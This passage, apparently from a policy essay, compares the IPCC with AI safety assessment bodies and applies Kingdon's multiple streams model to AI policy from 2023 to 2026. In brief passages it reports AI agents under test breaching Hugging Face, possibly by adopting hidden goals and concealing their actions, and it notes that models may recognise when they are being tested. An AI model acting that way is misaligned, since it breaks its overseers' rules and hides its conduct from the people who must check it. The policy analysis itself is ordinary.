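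The dispute also reached the IPCC. In 2002 its members had to vote on their chair for the first time, and the incumbent, Robert Watson, lost. According to Hughes, he lost because the Bush administration disliked his advocacy of climate action and because many members thought it was a developing country's turn. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025), a chapter on resistance to climate policy, describes how governments struggle with one another over the summaries, which they approve line by line. Hughes counted 50 interventions by the United States at a plenary meeting in 2010, 43 by Switzerland and 33 by Saudi Arabia. Ten countries accounted for 69 per cent of the speaking time from the floor. These figures show that a few well-staffed delegations had most of the influence over an organisation with nearly 200 members, although speaking often is not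 the same as obstructing.

The Toronto target called for a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2005, but by then the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by about a third. Some countries passed strong laws, including Britain, where the Big Ask campaign had demanded one. *International Cooperation*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, credits increasingly firm IPCC reports with driving the pledges that governments made in Paris in 2015 and strengthened in 2021, but judges that averting catastrophe would take much more. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* blames decades of vague national commitments, which it traces to politics. Experts put climate change on policy agendas almost forty years ago, but they have had far less control over what governments have done since.

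### Two AI assessments beside the IPCC

AI has two international bodies that resemble the IPCC. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. He leads a team of more than 30 writers. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

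The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that Paraguay and the United States voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

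| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1988 | Commissioned 2023, first full edition January 2025 | First meeting March 2026 |
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate authors and elect the leadership | A chair chosen by the British government leads the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for summaries | The writers | The panel's members |
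| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with short briefs in between |

Governments disagreed over this design. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a bloc of 134 developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Its author, Tony Oweke, had earlier negotiated for the bloc. The resulting design avoids the IPCC's slow fights over wording, but it also loses the benefit Ripert described, because officials who never have to approve a text have less reason to learn what is in it.

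The American position has changed even more. The United States largely designed the climate panel in the 1980s, but it is not among the 29 nations that nominated advisers to the Safety Report, and it voted against the UN AI panel's membership, although American scientists work on both the report and the AI panel.

Two 2026 reports treat catastrophe as a serious possibility without saying how likely it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers many more topics, including jobs, languages, schools and child abuse images. Its members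 write that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody can guarantee AI agents will follow instructions. The members reached a broad consensus on the text, but none had to endorse every point.

In September 2026 the panel published a brief on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The accompanying UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two explanations. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic computer security. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council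 on Foreign Relations points out, so the Hugging Face findings deserve somewhat less weight than an IPCC summary would.

Two days after that release, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are less independent than they look. Watson's defeat shows the risk an assessor takes by campaigning. The UN panel's links to companies and donors also raise doubts. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics in Washington had made much the same charge against Open Philanthropy.

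### A measured trend and a forecast

Climate scientists can point to rising carbon dioxide and temperatures, which anybody with the right instruments can check. AI researchers can also point to rising trends, but these track ability, which does not measure danger in the way that temperature measures warming. The UN panel's July report shows the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rising from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The companies also hold most of the relevant data, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some models may also recognise when somebody is testing them, a problem that climate scientists do not face when measuring the atmosphere.

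The contrast was smaller when climate first reached the agenda, because the Villach scientists were also making a forecast. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that it would take a decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. Lack of proof is a poor reason for keeping a danger off the agenda. But the climate scientists had a physical theory that almost all their colleagues accepted, and they argued mainly about how much warming would occur and how soon. AI researchers still disagree about whether the feared mechanism would operate at all outside a few incidents and laboratory tests. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach narrow that disagreement a little, because agents broke rules in real systems, but they are little evidence of whether people could regain control of a far more capable agent.

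Industry has also behaved differently. The Global Climate Coalition disputed the danger of climate change, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction warning and their firms have lobbied over particular rules. Politicians therefore cannot easily dismiss the warning as an attack on business, but they may suspect that it serves the AI companies.

Of the differences between AI and climate change, the one that most favours regulation is that AI involves fewer actors. Cutting emissions means changing how nearly every country produces energy. In 2025, by the UN panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private firms made 91 per cent of them. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most frontier development between them. But if either refused, the other's rules could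 look like a unilateral sacrifice, which is close to the argument that won 95 votes in the Senate.

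## The multiple streams model and the policy window of 2023

By autumn 2022, prominent people had been warning about catastrophic AI risk for eight years, and governments had done little about it. A year later, the British prime minister had hosted an international summit on the subject, and the American president had ordered AI companies to report their safety tests. Kingdon's multiple streams model is an attempt to explain long delays that end suddenly. He distrusted the saying that some ideas succeed because their time has come, and asked what makes officials ready to accept an idea at one moment and not another.

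### How the model works

Kingdon developed the model from American health and transport policy. He took its basic idea from the "garbage can" theory that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. As Signé summarises it, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities for decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Officials have little time and poor information, and they can see the same problem in several ways. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, point out that people therefore often have to choose before they know what they want.

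In the problem stream, officials come to notice a condition. They usually do so in one of three ways:

- An indicator changes. Somebody regularly counts the cars speeding past a school, and the number goes up.
- A focusing event happens, such as a driver hitting a child.
- Feedback arrives from an existing programme. Parents complain that the crossing the council painted last year has made no difference.

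A training handout from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, lists three ways a condition people have noticed becomes a problem for government. People compare the condition with their ideals, compare their country with others, or put the condition in a different category. For example, a child's death on the road becomes the council's business if the town starts treating it as a result of bad street design instead of an accident.

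In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions. Kingdon pictured a "policy primeval soup" in which proposals collide, combine and change, and he thought that new combinations of familiar ideas mattered more than wholly new ones. An idea survives if specialists think it is technically feasible, if it fits the values of the people who must accept it, and if they can tolerate its expected cost. Getting people used to an idea takes years, and Kingdon called this work "softening up". For example, a council engineer might show his speed hump design to every new councillor until, after ten years, the idea no longer sounds odd. Attention moves much faster, so policy entrepreneurs have their solutions ready beforehand.

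The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and parties, and the people who hold office. A change of government often gives officials a motive and an opportunity to act. People in this stream also bargain, whereas in the other two they mostly try to persuade one another.

A policy window opens when a change in the problem stream or the politics stream makes officials willing to act. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open without warning. A policy entrepreneur then has to couple the streams by convincing officials that a particular solution addresses a problem they are concerned about and suits them politically. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can prepare for the wave but cannot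 create it.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the blogger gabsherm described three American laws that responded to crises with proposals written beforehand. Congress built its 2008 bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, old proposals for surveillance became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. gabsherm wants advocates of AI safety to have proposals ready in the same way, but acknowledges that all three laws grew out of relationships inside government. They are weaker evidence that outside campaigners could do the same.

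### Why the issue stayed off the agenda before 2023

If Kingdon is right, at least one stream must have been unready before 2023, and the problem stream clearly was. AI did make news, most of all when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the world champion at the board game Go. But according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, the victory helped to drive Chinese investment. Stephen Hawking's warning in 2014 that AI could end the human race got wide attention, but nobody had a figure that measured the danger and no disaster had happened. Governments also had no programmes on catastrophic AI risk to give them feedback.

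Little of the alarm reached American officials. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI, about 2,300 pages, that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. He recorded the problems, solutions, events, indicators and frames in each paragraph. He sorted most of these into "traditional" concerns, such as economic growth, military rivalry and the supply of engineers, and "transformative" ones, such as fairness, human rights and public protest. A hybrid group covered subjects such as privacy and safety, which officials often discussed as a way of getting people to adopt AI.

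In the documents, 84 per cent of the indicators and nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events were traditional. Only 10 documents contained a scandal, disaster or protest. The well-publicised warnings of Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared, though Schiff had expected to find them. The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits.

Ethics appeared as a frame in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. But innovation was the leading frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Officials tended to raise ethical concerns in introductions and mission statements and drop them in their proposals. Schiff offers two explanations from Kingdon's model. Sweeping reforms, such as strict precautionary rules, may have gone beyond what American policymakers would accept, and there was no technical way to achieve many ethical aims. In 2019 the US standards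 agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should take ethics into account, but it was unsure how to do this or whether the science was ready. A third explanation is that each agency saw AI through its existing job, so the road safety agency could deal with driverless cars but not with inequality.

Schiff coded everything himself, studied mainly the executive branch, and did not measure catastrophic risk separately. Still, his results make the silence on catastrophic risk less surprising. If officials struggled to turn concern about biased software into proposals, they were unlikely to do better with a danger that nobody had seen.

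British politicians knew about the idea of catastrophic AI risk and set it aside. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy immediately followed. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

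For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, from late 2019 through 2020, about how they saw such risks. The interviewees included officials in the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Most thought that existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. One interviewee who wrote AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a large international crisis involving AI. Another blamed a lack of time and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

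Interviewees also gave examples of softening up. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", a phrase closer to the language officials already used. Another had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of one such risk, although the member of Congress did not much care about the issue. A third hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". The interviews show people working to make the subject respectable before any policy window had opened, but they cannot show how common these attitudes were, since Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through their own contacts and referrals.

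Kingdon's model passes this test fairly easily, because none of the three streams was ready. There had been no focusing event, nobody had worked out a rule that officials thought feasible, and governments in London and Washington mainly wanted growth and a lead over their rivals. These years therefore cannot show which stream mattered most. Some softening up had still occurred. The British strategy of 2021 had a section on catastrophic risks near its end, and fellowships had begun to place sympathetic staff in Congress.

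### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The table applies Kingdon's terms to the events of 2023, mostly as Ritchie and colleagues describe them.

| Event | Problem | Solution on offer | Political opening | Who joined them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Software that can attempt almost any written task | Leave it to existing regulators | Rishi Sunak had become prime minister weeks earlier and wanted growth | Nobody |
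| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies racing to build larger models | A six-month pause, followed by new regulators | Parliament was debating a data protection bill | The Future of Life Institute tried; the MP Damian Collins took up part of the case |
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May | A founder of the field fears his own work | None | Intense press interest | Nobody |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Extinction, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war | None | Heads of AI companies signed | The Center for AI Safety joined problem and politics only |
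| Sunak's turn, May to June | The same danger | An international summit | Britain wanted a global role after leaving the EU | Sunak, at the urging of three company heads |
| UK taskforce, June | Only the companies were testing their models | A government team to do it | The government had already promised £100 million | Sunak and Ian Hogarth |
| US executive order, October | Dangerous abilities in future models, among many other harms | Compulsory reports on training and safety tests | A president can issue orders without a vote in Congress | President Joe Biden |
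| Bletchley summit, November | Risks that cross borders | A declaration, joint testing and further summits | The United States and China both came | Sunak |

ChatGPT let the public and politicians try a powerful AI system for themselves. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, a total no earlier app had reached so quickly. It was not a focusing event in the usual sense, because Thomas Birkland defines such events as sudden, fairly rare and typically harmful, and ChatGPT had harmed hardly anyone.

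The British government at first used the window opened by ChatGPT's arrival to pursue an economic policy it already favoured. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products like ChatGPT, and that existing regulators should police how people used them. The government then announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose main purpose was to give Britain AI capabilities of its own.

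The pause letter came out in the same month as the white paper. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training anything larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the director of the Cambridge centre on existential risk and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur. The pause was a weak proposal by Kingdon's criteria because it would have been hard to enforce, it conflicted with the government's wish to make Britain an "AI superpower", and the companies would have borne the cost. No government adopted it. But the letter also called for regulators, certification and liability rules, which were easier to accept. In a debate on the data protection bill, Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

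Hinton had helped start the AI boom with an image-recognition system his team built in 2012. He left Google to talk freely about the risks, and said he had some regrets about his life's work. He had no policy to promote, which makes him a problem broker rather than a policy entrepreneur. Officials could not easily dismiss him as ignorant of the technology or as someone who stood to gain from the alarm, as they might a campaigner.

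Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was the change of category that Cochrane describes. It moved AI from a group of technologies that included broadband and biotechnology to the dangers that states already manage through health agencies, armies and treaties. Because the statement proposed no remedy, people who disagreed about licensing or a pause could all sign it, and Hinton and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did. But it also gave ministers who fully agreed with it no policy to act on.

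Those three company heads helped to fill the gap. They met Sunak in May, discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, much as the Lords committee had suggested five years earlier. In June Sunak announced a summit for November. He wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. This was the first time in 2023 that someone in power joined all three streams. Sunak can fairly be called the policy entrepreneur because he risked his reputation on the summit, but the company heads had brought him the warning and a proposal that put no legal duty on them.

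Sunak kept the existing taskforce and its £100 million, redirected it towards safety and appointed Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and written publicly against rushing to build AI as capable as people. Officials modelled the AI taskforce's way of working on the taskforce that had obtained Britain's Covid vaccines. In November the AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that two years earlier he would have thought the idea "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong", but that the institute began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model.

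Researchers also produced a regulatory proposal that officials could use. They observed that the most capable models needed far more computing power than others, and that the amount was growing about fourfold each year. A government could therefore regulate a handful of "frontier" models and leave most companies alone. Critics thought that this would centralise power and direct effort towards speculative risks. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the British history, was also the first author of a widely cited 2023 paper on frontier regulation, so the history may be more favourable to the idea than an outsider's account would be.

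The idea spread quickly. EU negotiators proposed extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", first defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and added these duties to the AI Act, which was already going through the legislature. Biden's executive order, issued just before delegates gathered at Bletchley Park, required American developers of systems more advanced than any that then existed to report their training runs and safety tests. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and the effect of AI on workers. In both cases, the measures on catastrophic risk were easier to adopt because they were part of a larger package.

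The hardest question for the summit's organisers was whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed an invitation, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China sent a delegation and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States and the EU. The 29 signatories agreed that frontier AI posed particular risks, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that countries needed to align their approaches to safety. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models, and governments planned further summits.

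None of this required companies to do anything. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said the companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man". By the end of 2023 catastrophic AI risk was on the British policy agenda, but rules for the developers of frontier models had not reached the decision agenda.

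### Which solutions got through the window

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, after people had presented AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. She regards the ability to set this agenda as a separate form of power in the digital era. The history by Ritchie and colleagues puts more weight on continuity, since Britain kept its hands-off approach to regulation throughout. The two accounts are compatible if the government changed what it paid attention to and which institutions it built, but not its position on binding law.

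Cheung's word "perceived" matters for Kingdon's model because the crisis of 2023 consisted of a popular product and a series of warnings, and no accident had occurred. Those who issued the warnings also kept building the technology. An earlier essay by Cheung, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), repeats the industry critic Meredith Whittaker's question of why developers do not stop if they think the technology could be so harmful. One possible answer is that each company expects its rivals to carry on, but the developers' decision to continue explains why some observers took the warnings for publicity.

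In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane (2024) compared three early international responses to generative AI: a process the G7 countries began at Hiroshima, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Bletchley summit. She found that a few rich countries dominated them, that officials thought mostly in terms of managing risk, and that the public had little part. In a later summary, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she writes that the debate became largely one of existential against immediate risks, which left out what the technology is for. Her term "governance fix" adapts "technological fix", an older term for the belief that engineers can solve a social problem quickly and cheaply.

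She judges these efforts by the standards of Responsible Innovation, a school of thought whose proponents want the public to help decide the direction of a technology. Someone who thinks extinction could come soon might prefer a small group of experts who can move fast. Her description is persuasive even to readers who do not share her standards, and it agrees with earlier American evidence. Of the 63 documents Schiff studied, 57 mentioned experts, but only 24 made a concrete call for public engagement.

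Kingdon's criteria help explain which proposals governments adopted in 2023. A summit, a testing institute and a panel of scientists were feasible and cheap, and they did not require any company or government to give up much. A pause or a licensing law would have failed at least one of those tests at the time. The warnings put the issue on the agenda, but governments adopted the proposals that needed the least agreement.

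### Objections to the model

Critics doubt that the streams are as separate as Kingdon made them. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, he separated them for analysis, partly to describe the American system, where the president might raise a problem and the bureaucracy might produce the solutions. In Britain in 2023, the same people were active in all three streams. The company heads signed the warning, proposed a solution and had access to the prime minister. Hogarth signed the pause letter and then ran the government's taskforce.

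Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, object that the model leaves unclear who acts in each stream. They suggest that epistemic communities define problems, groups devoted to a particular policy tool develop solutions, and coalitions of advocates fight the political battles. This division is clearer, but the AI researchers would still fall into two groups, because they supplied both the warning and the idea of regulating by computing power.

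A defender of Kingdon can reply that the streams need separate causes, not separate participants. The Lords committee proposed its summit in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Sunak took office because his predecessor, Liz Truss, lasted only 49 days in office. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and nobody had planned the coincidence. This reply holds for the opening of the window but is weaker for the months after May 2023, when company heads, researchers and ministers were shaping the problem and the solution together.

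Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. After any successful policy, a scholar can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood and call the moment a window. If Sunak had ignored the company heads, the same scholar could have written that the window closed before anyone used it. The model can also accommodate the events of 2025, when Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, a change that Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls a "sharp turn".

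Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that scholars can confuse a metaphor with a model, which makes it harder to develop testable theories. Cairney and Jones observe that a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. They cite a review of 311 applications, most of which used Kingdon only superficially. Supporters have tried to make the approach more rigorous. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis set out hypotheses and ways of measuring each stream.

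A prediction would be the best answer to the charge of hindsight, and Schiff made a modest one. He finished revising his article in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. He wrote that the window for AI policy had not yet closed, and that entrepreneurs who could turn their concerns into concrete solutions might find a willing audience. Within thirteen months several had found one, although more for catastrophic risk than for the social and ethical concerns he was studying. The prediction was too vague to count for much, since he gave no date and did not say which solutions would succeed.

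The response to a serious AI accident may provide a sharper test of Kingdon's account. Chatham House (2026) recommends that governments give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers with agreed conditions for their use, and prepare ways to shut down models and explain the crisis to the public. If governments respond to an accident by adopting proposals that were already prepared, Kingdon's account will look stronger. If they improvise, the evidence will favour punctuated equilibrium, a rival theory developed by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They argue that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts, and that a burst may need little softening up if the decision moves to people less committed to the existing policy.

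Both theories fit parts of what happened in Britain. The summit had been proposed five years earlier and went ahead when an opportunity arose, as Kingdon would expect. The taskforce's change of direction is closer to what Baumgartner and Jones describe. It came once the prime minister had taken a personal interest, within about three months of a white paper that had advised against acting on the models themselves.

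## How policy windows close and reopen, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 policy window closed quickly. Within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious American bill on catastrophic AI risk, a new president had revoked Biden's order on AI, and the third summit in the series had shifted its focus to investment. Yet in September 2026 members of Congress were again demanding urgent action, and two of them proposed a far stronger measure than any that governments had considered in 2023.

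### Why attention fades

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Commons Social Change Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, and the study guide SuperSummary between them list these:

- People believe they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.
- They try to get action, fail, and stop spending effort on it.
- The crisis that drew attention passes.
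- Key officials leave.
- No single proposal emerges for people to unite behind.

The economist Anthony Downs had described a similar pattern in 1972, in an essay on the environment. Thingfinder (2018), a blog, quotes his account of the "issue-attention cycle", in which a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The condition is bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
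2. **Alarmed discovery.** Dramatic events wake the public, which is enthusiastic about solving the problem soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money or real sacrifices.
4. **Decline.** They become discouraged, bored or threatened, and another issue takes over.
5. **Post-problem.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies that governments created earlier carry on working.

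Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt only a minority, that arise from arrangements many people benefit from, and that do not stay exciting. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions, since hardly anyone has suffered from it and many people use or profit from AI. It fits the third less well because each new model brings fresh news. Downs also observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. With AI, any danger probably grows as systems improve, so it can increase while attention falls.

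Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested the cycle on changes in American government organisations in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). Organisational change peaked either in the same period as public concern or in the next one. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Biden's executive order on AI, both from autumn 2023, fit that finding. If it holds generally, a campaign that arrives later has to work against declining attention.

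### The closing of 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047 seems at first to fit Kingdon's second reason for a window closing, failure to get action. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill to cover models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general could have sued them over "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure.

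OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection challenged an idea that researchers had brought to governments in 2023, that computing power could identify which models to regulate.

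Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it drops the vetoed bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement. The veto closed the policy window for the first bill, but it also gave Wiener time to write one the governor could accept.

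The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is a much clearer case of a policy window closing, because the people in office changed. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had acted by executive order alone, so Trump could undo the policy with another order.

At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". France used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of investment. In Kingdon's terms, the crisis had passed without anyone solving it. As Cheung's account of Britain in 2023 implies, the crisis was one of perception, so it could fade when people's attention moved on. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had also given governments a different worry by releasing a cheap and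 capable model.

Britain renamed its institute a few days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on security threats such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. His party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government kept putting off the bill. The institute may have made the delay easier to defend, since ministers could point to something they had already done. The institute kept testing models, much as Downs would have expected of an agency founded at the height of public concern.

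### The organised opposition

Many people worked to close this window, though Kingdon's list can give the impression that windows close by themselves. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 article, describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger and argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Some important lawmakers had already toned down their warnings. According to the article, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had been "freaked out" by frontier systems a year earlier.

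The campaign then moved into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel 2026) reports that supporters and opponents of AI had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm races by June 2026. *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (Dulani 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency firms went on to spend record amounts and were turning towards state politics.

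Industry money went to both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards. In July the group started a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The spending therefore reflects disagreement among AI companies as well as between companies and campaigners.

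Opponents also tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after Republican governors joined Democrats in objecting. Trump could not repeal state AI laws himself, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

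In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), the political scientist Alan Bloomfield criticized research on norms for giving special status to the entrepreneurs who promote new ones and for mostly studying resistance in cases where it failed. He called defenders of the established order "norm antipreneurs" and argued that they usually have the advantage. They can rely on existing rules and habits, and they often need to block a proposal at only one of the many points where it can fail, while its supporters have to win at all of them.

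Under the established order in American AI, companies could build what they liked without asking permission. The lobbyists against SB 1047 were defending that order, which makes them antipreneurs in exactly Bloomfield's sense, and they needed to persuade only the governor. The term fits the push to override state laws less well, because by 2025 several states had changed the order and the industry wanted Congress to write a new rule. The industry then had to win each vote in Congress, which may be part of why it lost so badly in the Senate.

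By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the people warning about AI. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets this as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was an easy target, since a 2024 survey had found it 70 per cent left-leaning and about two-thirds male. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made the related charge that Anthropic's allies were backing supposedly independent groups.

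The attacks do not seem to have calmed people. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll cannot show whether the attacks raised that figure or left it unchanged.

### Pressure builds again

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The pause letter had called for a six-month pause, and the extinction statement had proposed no specific policy. The new statement named both a danger and a remedy in a sentence or two, but did not explain who would enforce the ban or judge whether the consensus existed.

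The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign. The institute later gathered people from left and right behind a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. These aims are broad enough to attract people who disagree on most other issues.

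Some researchers also dropped their reluctance to campaign in public. The advocates Bliss studied had feared that a mass movement would politicise the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a campaign to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation, partly by sponsoring social media influencers. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, had decided that the field had plenty of findings and needed people to explain them. He appeared in a popular video with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which drew 5.8 million views on YouTube.

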